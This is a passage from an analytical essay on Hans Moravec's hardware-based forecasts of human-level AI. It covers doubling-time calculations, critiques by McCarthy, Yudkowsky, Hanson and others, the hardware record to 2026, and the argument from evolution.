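As before, $R$ is the required speed, $C$ the speed the budget buys at the start, and $T$ the doubling time. In 1998, Moravec gave 500 MIPS as the computing available to an individual AI program, which is $C$, and 100 million MIPS as the requirement, $R$. $R$ is therefore 200,000 times $C$, or 17.6 doublings away. For $T$, he reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and apparently every 12 months in the late 1990s. If these rates continue, the formula gives 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively.

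The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing power, always starting from 500 MIPS in 1998 and treating one instruction as one operation.

| Operations per second required | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec, 1988) | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, 2020) | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |
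| 10^17 (Bostrom, 1998) | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

At these rates, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by three to seven years. The doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole wait, though most of the argument over these forecasts has been about the brain. Lengthening the doubling time from 12 months to 24 adds 17.6 years to Moravec's date, as much as raising the brain estimate 200,000-fold would add at the 12-month rate.

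Moravec himself concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. That is up to 14 years later than the 12-month rate implies, so he was not simply extending the latest trend.

### Choosing a doubling time

In Moravec's data, mechanical calculators improved a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980, the computing available at a given cost grew a millionfold, doubling every two years. The data therefore curved upward on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and he thought the doubling time might shrink further.

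Moravec knew that people in the chip industry expected the growth to stop, but he replied that they had expected this before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometers, experienced engineers warned that the light used to print circuits was too coarse and that the chips would overheat. They also worried that each component would contain so few of the impurity atoms it needs to work that chance variation would ruin most components. Research laboratories had developed solutions years earlier, and manufacturers adopted them once they had to. In 1996 there were similar warnings, now about details of 0.1 micrometers and factories costing a billion dollars. Moravec expected new components based on quantum interference to take over when ordinary transistors reached their limits, and perhaps to speed up the growth.

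This is a fair argument against predicting an abrupt end to progress. It is much weaker support for a doubling every year, since the industry could solve all of those problems and still slow down to the pace of the 1960s. That slowdown would move the date from 2016 to 2033.

### Which computer?

The formula also needs a budget. A $20 million supercomputer costs 20,000 times as much as a $1,000 computer, so if both get the same speed per dollar, $1,000 computers reach any given speed 14.3 doublings later. That is 14 years at a 12-month doubling time, 21 at 18 months and 29 at 24 months.

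Moravec's 1998 paper put the biggest supercomputers within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to be more than fast enough by about 2008. But he doubted that anyone would use such a machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, so he used the later date when sufficiently powerful computers would reach that price.

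The history of AI laboratories gave reason to be pessimistic about budgets. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes researchers using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Spending per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990. A forecaster in 1965 who assumed that the $10 million budget would last would have greatly overestimated the computing power AI researchers were using 25 years later.

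In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec why, if the speed of each researcher's computer determines the pace of progress, one shouldn't fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, a workstation costs the same and does 100 MIPS in year 1, and the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers on workstations, full AI arrives in year 20. With ten researchers who each have a $10 million machine, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then.

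Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed, their cost, and how quickly a given number of people and machines could run them. He added that if large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the best plan would be to stop research and then hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec never supplied these quantities, so his choice of a $1,000 machine rests on a judgment about economics. That judgment has held up poorly, because AI companies now run their models in large data centers, where one installation serves many users and doesn't have to pay for itself by replacing one person.

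### Moravec's dates from 1976 to 1998

In 1976, Moravec plotted the price of a transistor from $100 in 1951 to a twentieth of a cent. Allowing for gains in speed and reliability, he found that prices fell tenfold every five years. A small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 already cost only $1,000, and he estimated that a million of them, costing $1 billion, would match a brain. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as processors went into televisions, washing machines and cars, and tenfold in the five after that. A machine that matched a brain would then cost $1 million in 1986. Without the extra drop from these new uses, the same thousandfold fall would have taken 15 years.

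Two years later, Moravec was more cautious. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) still expected enough computing power within a decade "at great cost", but he did not expect a $10 million machine to provide it until the turn of the century. His 1976 schedule had put that machine in 1981, about 17 years earlier.

His estimate of the brain had hardly changed, so the prices explain the whole delay in his forecast. In 1976 he used cheap microcomputers, at $1,000 for roughly one PDP-10 of computing. In 1978 he used big scientific computers, which cost $10 million and did the work of about 100 PDP-10s, or $100,000 per PDP-10. That hundredfold difference adds ten years at his usual rate. He also dropped the boom, which had saved five years, and started two years later. A forecast based on the price of a thousand small computers gives a very different date from one based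 on a single large computer. Whether the small ones can work together as a brain is an engineering question that can't be settled from the price curve.

In the 1978 article, Moravec also estimated a date without using prices, by comparing technology with evolution. He noticed that evolution took roughly 300 million years for each of several big steps in intelligence, while technology had taken about 30 years to get from electronic switches to computers and about another 30 to get from computers to semi-intelligent programs. Adding one more 30-year step gave him "truly smart machines by 2010".

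His later dates moved less. The table gives the year he expected a machine at each price to have enough computing power for human equivalence.

| Written | Machine | Enough computing by |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $1 million | 1986 |
| 1978 | $10 million | about 2000 |
| 1988 | $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | $1,000 | 2030 |
| 1998 | Supercomputer costing tens of millions | about 2008 |
| 1998 | $1,000 | before 2030 |

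Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. But the price of computing had also started falling faster, so the date when he expected a cheap computer to match the brain stayed almost unchanged.

Moravec's date for the machines themselves differed slightly from his date for the hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) projected "humanlike competence" in $1,000 computers in forty years, or about 2038. He expected four generations of robots, each lasting a decade and comparable in turn to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he dated the first generation to 2000–2010, which puts the human one in the 2030s. He suspected that progress would be slower than this schedule at first and faster later.

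### What the 1988 book predicted

Moravec is sometimes said to have wrongly predicted human-level AI for 2010. The best-known version of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes an imaginary conversation in which Moravec presents his book *Mind Children* and predicts strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". The imaginary Moravec reasons that supercomputers will do 10 trillion operations per second by then, that the brain does the same, and that two tenfold errors in the same direction would delay the result by only about seven years.

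Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this was probably a misreading. He quoted what he took to be the source, where Moravec wrote that if the rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano took the book to mean that AI would transform the world somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster of AI, pointed to the heading on page 68, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. After skimming the book, he found that the heading referred to computing power in a personal computer. He also found a passage suggesting that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, but no earlier or more exact prediction.

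Moravec didn't predict strong AI for 2010 in *Mind Children* (1988). That was his date for a supercomputer with enough raw speed, and he had watched AI researchers go without supercomputers for two decades. His forty-year horizon for human equivalence in machines appears in the 1988 heading and in a description of Moravec (1988), so it wasn't a later repair to an argument that had begun to look bad by 1998, as Yudkowsky had suggested earlier in the same thread it may have been. Yudkowsky's reading does raise the reasonable question of why, if computing power is what holds AI back, somebody with $10 million wouldn't get there first. Moravec's answer was economic, and a reader who rejects it can fairly say that his premises point to an earlier date than the one he gave.

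In 2004, Moravec remembered predicting a $10,000 computer with 10 trillion operations per second by "about 2020 or 2030". The 1998 preface also mentions $10,000, but the sentence Christiano quoted gives $1,000. The two prices are compatible, because a fall from $10 million to $1,000 over twenty years is tenfold every five years, which puts the $10,000 machine at about 2025. At that rate, two tenfold errors shift the date by ten years. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives seven years because it assumes a doubling every year.

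### The hardware record to 2026

The forecast dates for supercomputers were good, and if anything too late. Moravec reported in 2004 that several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second by the early 2000s. Virginia Tech had just linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that reached that speed for about $6 million, several years earlier and at a lower cost than the 1988 forecast. IBM's Blue Gene/L exceeded 10^14 in 2005, ahead of Moravec's "decade hence". A footnote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says supercomputers reached 10 trillion operations per second in 2008, but that is the year one first passed 10^15.

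Bostrom's calculation in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. With a doubling every 18 months, supercomputers would have reached Moravec's figure for the brain, 10^14, around the beginning of 2007 and Bostrom's own figure, 10^17, around the beginning of 2022. They reached 10^17 in 2018. In June 2026 the fastest machine listed by TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers on a standard test of arithmetic, was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about 22,000 times Moravec's figure and 2,200 times Carlsmith's.

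Growth has slowed, however. The top speed doubled about every 13 months from Bostrom's starting point to the K computer of late 2011, and about every 23 months from the K computer to LineShine. If the earlier pace had continued, the fastest machine of 2026 would be roughly fifty times as fast as LineShine.

The $1,000 computer is harder to judge because the answer depends on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999, has a peak speed of about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s with ordinary 32-bit numbers and more than 10^14 with the less precise 16-bit numbers common in AI. On this measure, Moravec's prediction for home computers has more or less come true several years early, if we ignore the cost of the rest of the computer.

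Desktop computers have not reached the number of instructions per second that Moravec said was necessary. A good desktop processor might have 16 cores, each running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing perhaps four instructions per cycle. That makes 320,000 MIPS, about a three-hundredth of his requirement. Starting from his 500 MIPS in 1998, instructions per second have doubled roughly every three years, while peak FLOP/s per $1,000 have doubled about every 19 months. Both are slower than the doubling every 12 months or less that he had hoped for.

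The two measures separated because chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds much after the mid-2000s without overheating the chips, so they put more processors side by side instead. Graphics chips took this furthest, with thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same steps on different numbers. They are very well suited to neural networks and to tasks like looking for edges at a million points in an image, but a program that has to make one decision after another may run no faster on them than on an ordinary processor.

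Moravec's MIPS were closer to the ordinary kind of speed. He told his reviewers in 1998 that he took his figures for recent machines from suites of test programs that exercise calculation, memory and other functions, and that the suites usually agreed within a factor of two. Sandberg warned in the same exchange that MIPS depend heavily on the test and the type of processor, and may be a poor guide to very different systems. This mattered little while most computers were built alike, but the choice of unit now changes the answer by a factor of several hundred, or about eight doublings. FLOP seem the better match for the retina's work, which repeats the same few steps across an image. Whether they are also the better match for the rest of the brain depends on how much of its work can be done in parallel this way.

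Even measured in FLOP, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has fallen slowly in price. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 did 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $699, which met the 1988 target for a $1,000 computer 13 years early. Nearly eight years later, the RTX 5080 offered about 3.5 times as much speed per dollar at launch prices, which implies a doubling time of over four years. Two cards are a small sample, and the comparison leaves out less precise arithmetic, where much of the recent improvement has occurred. Still, anyone extending Moravec's curve from 2026 has little reason to use a 12-month doubling time.

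### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil made the argument famous. His chart *Exponential Growth of Computing* lists Moravec's computer data among its sources, so his trend is not independent evidence for Moravec's. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. But in 1999 he still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020. Reaching his estimate from Moravec's 500 MIPS would require 25 doublings in 22 years, or one every ten or eleven months.

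Kurzweil got such a fast pace by assuming that the doubling time would keep shrinking. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, describe how he grouped computing with biological evolution and earlier technology as examples of one accelerating process. His hardware date was wrong, since the RTX 5080 came out five years after his deadline and still falls short of his figure by a factor of several hundred in 32-bit arithmetic. His better-known prediction is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by convincing a judge in conversation that it is human. That prediction concerns what machines can do, so the hardware error doesn't determine whether it is right.

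### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

Forecasters have so much freedom in choosing the budget and the doubling time that they could arrive at almost any date they liked. Some suspect that people choose a date just early enough for AI to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that the computer scientist Pattie Maes had compared predictions about copying minds into computers with the years the predictors would turn seventy, and found that the dates matched, though nobody kept her data.

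Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. For 55 predictions they could also estimate when the predictor would die, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of that date. AI Impacts used a later version of the data and found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. If people tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older predictors should give much shorter waits, so this is fairly strong evidence against the law as a general rule. It doesn't rule out wishful thinking in particular people. Moravec and Kurzweil were both born in 1948 and would be about eighty at the dates they favored, which fall between 2028 and 2030.

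Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. They mistakenly compared these groups to conclude that experts did no better than anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column they had used recorded how each person reached a prediction, such as by a model or by expert judgment, not whether the person was an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two authors about the coding.

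When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictors' fields, waits of 10 to 25 years made up 54% of predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. Half of that last group expected to wait more than 75 years. Each group is small. The error doesn't affect the lifetime test, which didn't use the expert column.

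Moravec's forecasts don't fit the joke very well. According to his 1998 preface, he thought humanlike machines were ten years away in 1978, later twenty, and then forty in both 1988 and 1998. His estimates grew longer mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a large machine.

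## Whether enough hardware is enough for intelligence

Hardware trends can predict when machines will become intelligent only if good enough software follows soon after the hardware becomes affordable. Moravec thought it would, because he had watched AI programs improve about as fast as researchers got better computers. John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI, told him in 1976 that he doubted it.

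### Skills at each speed

Most of Moravec's evidence comes from computer vision. In 1998, Moravec listed what programs could do with live images at different speeds:

- at 1 MIPS, follow a white line or a white spot
- at 10 MIPS, follow a complicated gray patch, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did
- at 100 MIPS, follow a road
- at 1,000 MIPS, keep a rough three-dimensional map of the surroundings
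- at 10,000 MIPS, find solid objects in a cluttered scene

The last entry was partly an extrapolation. Programs could already pick objects out of a bin, but they took about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine. That is about 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS machine would finish in about 3.6 seconds.

Programs for reading text developed similarly. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples replaced them. Moravec thought the extra speed had changed the method. A 1-MIPS program has to be so efficient that only a careful programmer can write it, while a 100-MIPS program can evaluate so many possibilities, using so many adjustable numbers, that learning sets those numbers better than a person could.

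He also blamed hardware for AI's long run of disappointing results. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were soon driving across the country.

The timing fits Moravec's theory well. If clever programming were the main thing missing, thirty years of it on 1-MIPS machines should have achieved more. But he never compares a program from 1960 with one from 1990 on the same task and computer, which is necessary to measure how much the programming had improved.

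Chess was the main public exception to the freeze, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Over forty years, chess programs went from terrible to world champion while the number of move sequences they examined grew ten-million-fold. Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and better scoring of positions, but he thought the extra searching mattered most.

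Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought computing speed limited progress in those fields. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. These examples will therefore naturally show performance rising with speed, but they provide little evidence about the problems those researchers chose.

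Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had 100 trillion operations per second. But he still thought computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998.

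Another reviewer, the Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but had achieved little. He considered speed necessary but not sufficient. Moravec answered that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. He thought AI researchers had been using computers a hundred million times too weak. His argument gives good reason to expect failure on a weak machine, but it doesn't show that enough computing power would guarantee success.

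### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy (1976) disagreed with Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Both opinions make sense if AI is held back by a lack of ideas. Moravec later recalled McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

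Moravec had written that researchers already knew "brute force" solutions to most AI problems, meaning methods that would work if the computer were fast enough. McCarthy called this "simply false", and his best argument used Moravec's own estimates. From them, he calculated that a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 would need only about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if Moravec knew how to make a machine see, he could demonstrate it on a single picture, even if the result took hours.

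This objection is hard to answer if the premise is that the right program already exists and only needs a faster machine. It doesn't defeat the weaker premise that faster hardware, though it doesn't supply the program, makes one much easier to find. Moravec made this case too in the 1976 essay, arguing that more computing would let researchers compare competing methods by experiment instead of trying to work out the best one in advance. At 44 hours per picture, a researcher can process about 200 pictures a year. On a machine a million times as fast, each picture takes a sixth of a second.

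McCarthy half agreed. He wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase that Moravec proposed.

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allows that McCarthy's side can seem right that existing hardware is sufficient for reasoning, but he calls the idea "preposterous" for sensing, because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suspects that researchers neglected hardware partly because they feared AI would lose funding if they admitted their computers were far too small.

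McCarthy's first opinion has had a fair test. Supercomputers passed a billion times the speed of a PDP-10 in 2008, and human-level AI did not appear. His second opinion is still open, since nobody has made a computer from 1976 intelligent. The concession looks strongest, because the leading AI systems of 2026 depend both on far more than a millionfold increase in computing and on methods that nobody had in 1976.

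### Yudkowsky's three factors

Forty-five years later, Yudkowsky made a more general version of McCarthy's objection. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he says the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing a human-level AI needs at each level of knowledge. In symbols, if $C(t)$ is the computing available in year $t$, $K(t)$ is the state of knowledge and $R(K)$ is the computing required with that knowledge, then AI becomes possible in the first year when

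$$C(t) \ge R(K(t))$$

Moravec had a chart for $C$ and treated $R$ as fixed at the amount of computing a brain does. Yudkowsky objects that $R$ falls as people learn more, and that nobody knows where it started or how fast it falls.

Better methods could greatly shorten the wait for human-level AI. Suppose it needs a million times the computing power now available, and hardware doubles in power every two years. Hardware alone would take 20 doublings, or 40 years. If better methods also halve the requirement every two years, the wait falls to 20 years. A single discovery that cut the requirement a thousandfold would also save 20 years, and nobody could have predicted it from hardware prices.

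Yudkowsky also thinks the brain is a poor basis for these estimates. It runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that brains and computers use computation as differently as they use energy, so matching the brain's computation is no more meaningful than matching its power consumption.

Yudkowsky's comparison of computing to electrical power goes too far, because giving researchers more computation has repeatedly produced better AI programs, while supplying the same chips with more electricity has not. His example shows that equal resources don't guarantee equal results. That is enough to rule out a precise date for human-level intelligence, but not to show that the amount of computing is irrelevant.

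### Could a mind need less computing than a brain?

Yudkowsky is confident that somebody who knew enough could build a mind at least as capable as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. One reason is that brains are much slower than computers. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and under what neuroscientists call the "100-step rule", anything the brain does in the time it takes to perceive something can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once.

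A fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps have to wait for the result of the step before. So there should be tasks that a computer can do efficiently but the brain can do only in a roundabout and inefficient way.

Moravec agreed with much of this. He told his reviewers in 1998 that slow components limit the solutions available to the brain, and that robots with fast processors don't have this problem. He had seen the difference himself in 1992, when he tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data around that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

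This is a convincing argument about what is possible, but it doesn't show how much less computing power a mind could need, or when anyone will know how to build such a mind. Progress since then has also mostly been in the opposite direction. The neural networks behind current AI do enormous numbers of operations in parallel, on chips designed for that, although a language model that reasons at length before answering has to produce its words in sequence.

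Yudkowsky's other reason is that biology is wasteful. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each signal, and he estimates that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. Neurons are also far older than general intelligence, so evolution has had much less time to improve the brain's "software" than to improve neurons. He thinks this software is very unlikely to be anywhere near as efficient as it could be.

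In the discussion of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Jacob Cannell thought the brain was already about as good as physical limits allow for practical conventional computers. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the energy, pumping ions makes each operation use more energy without changing how many operations the brain needs. The point about software is stronger because it concerns the number of operations. But it is an expectation about how evolution works, and nobody has measured how many operations the brain wastes.

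### How much of the progress came from hardware?

Shulman defended Moravec's approach in the same discussion. He wrote that AI has improved because of more computing, more research and the passage of time, and that a forecast should use all three. But he concluded that computing deserves the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few.

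Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces a steady stream of new methods. She asked whether any reasonable amount of computing power would let the old game-playing methods match AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, or let a 1960s chatbot like ELIZA match the language model GPT-3. ELIZA worked by matching patterns in a short script, so a faster computer would have sped up its replies without improving them.

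Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested a way to reconcile the two views. Each method improves with more computing power until further increases hardly help. A new method may be only slightly better than an old one on a small computer, but it keeps improving on a larger one. Shulman added that new methods often work badly on old hardware, which means that much of what looks like progress in software is learning to use bigger machines. On this view, neither hardware nor software progress would have got very far without the other.

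Chess provides a rare direct test, because old programs can run on new computers and new programs can run with only the computing that old ones had. Christiano reported a comparison of Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8, a much later program. With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 by spending about a fiftieth as much on computing as the winner did, and with modern hardware, less than a thousandth as much. By this measure, hardware had improved far more than software.

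The answer changes if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015. Fritz can't practically reach that level however much computing power it gets, so the newer software becomes essential. Chess therefore supports Moravec when existing methods can reach the target, and McCarthy when they can't. Human-level AI was clearly out of reach of the methods that existed in 1976, and of those that existed in 1998.

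Yudkowsky's argument rules out reading a date for AI directly from a hardware chart. He acknowledges that it doesn't offer a better way to get one, and doubts that anybody can time such an invention more than about two years ahead. Christiano thought that fair critics should compare hardware forecasts with other forecasts made at the same time, and that the hardware forecasts had done relatively well by that standard. In 2021, Shulman judged that AI was years behind Moravec's schedule, but that the boom had come at roughly the amount of computing Moravec had expected.

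### If the software comes late

The premise can also fail in a way that makes AI arrive more abruptly. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, describe a common version of the hardware argument, in which cheap computers overtake the brain within a few decades, the software follows within another two decades, and human-level AI arrives before 2060. "Singularity" here means a period of extremely rapid progress that begins once AI can improve AI.

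Sandberg (2010) says in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of his conference talk, that the link between hardware and performance is weak in many fields. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as dramatically. He suggests that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that people have to do one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand could do in ten years.

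The billionfold comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, since nobody has a scale for measuring a billionfold improvement in intelligence. In chess, each equal gain in playing strength requires multiplying the computing power, so a huge increase in hardware produces a much more modest improvement in play. The point about experiments is more persuasive.

If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving until the software is written. Suppose a project can afford enough computing for one human-level AI in 2025, but nobody writes the program until 2045. If the amount of computing the project can afford doubles every two years, by then it can afford about a thousand times as much, enough to run a thousand copies at once, or perhaps fewer copies that think faster. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang". Salamon (2011) similarly argues that by the time the software exists,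 hardware may be able to run it much faster than a person thinks.

If hardware is the obstacle instead, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They will have little left for running copies, and further growth will have to wait for more computers. Sandberg concludes that AI would arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. He considers the sudden case more dangerous, because society would have little time to prepare and developers would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety.

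But this reasoning ignores that training an AI takes more computing power than running it. Moravec's factory computer is a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, so once it has trained the robot's mind, it can run a thousand copies. An AI that needs the world's largest computer for training can therefore still arrive with an overhang, with enough hardware already available to run many copies, so an early arrival need not be gradual.

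### The flooded landscape

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computer performance as water slowly rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the high peaks. The abilities on the peaks mattered to our ancestors' survival, so people do them well without noticing the effort. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048.

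Moravec's picture predicts the order in which machines will master different tasks as well as the date they will reach human-level intelligence, and the order is easier to check. His example for theorem proving was EQP, a program that in 1996 proved a conjecture about logic that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, which by his estimate is what the brain does in a second and a half. If so little computing could settle such a hard question, theorem proving does seem to be one of the less computationally demanding tasks, which machines should master early.

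Most of mathematics turned out to be much harder to automate than EQP's task, which was to search for a proof in a narrow field with very simple rules. About thirty years passed before AI could handle the longest proofs in mathematics. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page proof in 24 days.

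Fluent conversation came several years before that, although Moravec had put social interaction on a peak. AI is now better than most people at some difficult parts of social interaction, such as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But social interaction also includes skills that success in conversation doesn't cover, such as reading a face or knowing when to leave somebody alone.

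Progress on physical skills looks closer to what Moravec expected. Driverless cars carry paying passengers in several cities, and legged robots can walk and run over rough ground, so machines can now do at least part of what locomotion requires. Hand-eye coordination seems furthest behind. Robots with hands have achieved nothing comparable to AI's results in mathematics, and Shah and colleagues excluded physical work from their definition of AGI.

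Moravec was therefore right that manual skills would be harder for machines than proving theorems, but wrong to group conversation with manual skills. A likely reason is that language models could learn from the enormous amount people have written down of what they say to each other, while nobody has kept a comparable record of what fingers feel and do. Hanson asked in 1998 whether faster computers would help machines acquire the knowledge they lacked. Faster computers helped a great deal with conversation because the necessary knowledge was already recorded, but somebody still has to collect the knowledge needed for manual skills.

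## The argument from evolution and the computing needed to repeat it

Trends in hardware prices don't show how long intelligent software will take to write. The argument from evolution is meant to address this. If natural selection could find a working design without foresight, the search may not be very hard, and engineers who know what they are looking for should finish it much sooner. If they can't, they might still find a design by running something like evolution on a computer.

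### Moravec's comparison with flight

Moravec made this argument at the start of his 1976 essay. Evolution had built intelligent nervous systems in several branches of the animal kingdom, and he thought this should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He saw technology as much the same process, since inventors also try many possibilities and keep the best. But inventors can predict how simple cases will turn out and learn from each other's results, so they make progress orders of magnitude faster than evolution does.

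He also explained how a blind search can produce complex designs. Suppose a design has 100 parts, each with two possible forms. There are 2^100 possible designs, or about 10^30, far too many to try. But a search that settles ten parts at a time has to try only 1,024 combinations at each of ten stages, or about 10,000 in all. The effort grows exponentially with the size of a stage but only in proportion to the number of stages. Evolution also worked in stages, from molecules to cells to organs to whole animals. The resulting designs are less efficient than the best possible ones.

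A search that imitates evolution works only if it can detect a useful part before the whole is finished. A patch of light-sensitive skin, for example, helps an animal long before its descendants have eyes. It is much harder to know whether every step toward human intelligence was also useful when it appeared.

Moravec compared the development of AI with that of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and a few decades after people first managed it, their aircraft far surpassed the animals. He thought the main obstacle had been lack of power. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and those driven by human muscle had struggled because they had too little power for their weight, whereas with enough power even a shingle will fly. Once engineers had bad aircraft that flew, they could improve them by experiment, and he expected AI researchers to do the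 same with faster computers.

The history of flight supports Moravec's point about birds better than his point about power. Langley's full-sized aircraft of 1903 had a gasoline engine of about 52 horsepower and fell into the Potomac River on both attempts. Nine days after the second, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, after spending years learning to control gliders. Human-powered flight succeeded in August 1977, fifteen months after Moravec's essay, when a cyclist pedaled the very light Gossamer Condor around a figure-eight course of about a mile. His legs were no stronger than earlier pilots', but the aircraft needed much less power.

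People had watched birds for all of human history before anyone built an aircraft, so knowing that something is possible may be of little help in predicting when it will happen. The Wright brothers neither copied flapping wings nor repeated the evolution of birds. The comparison with flight is therefore a reason to think engineers can find their own route to intelligence, but it has little bearing on whether they could do so by imitating evolution.

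### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

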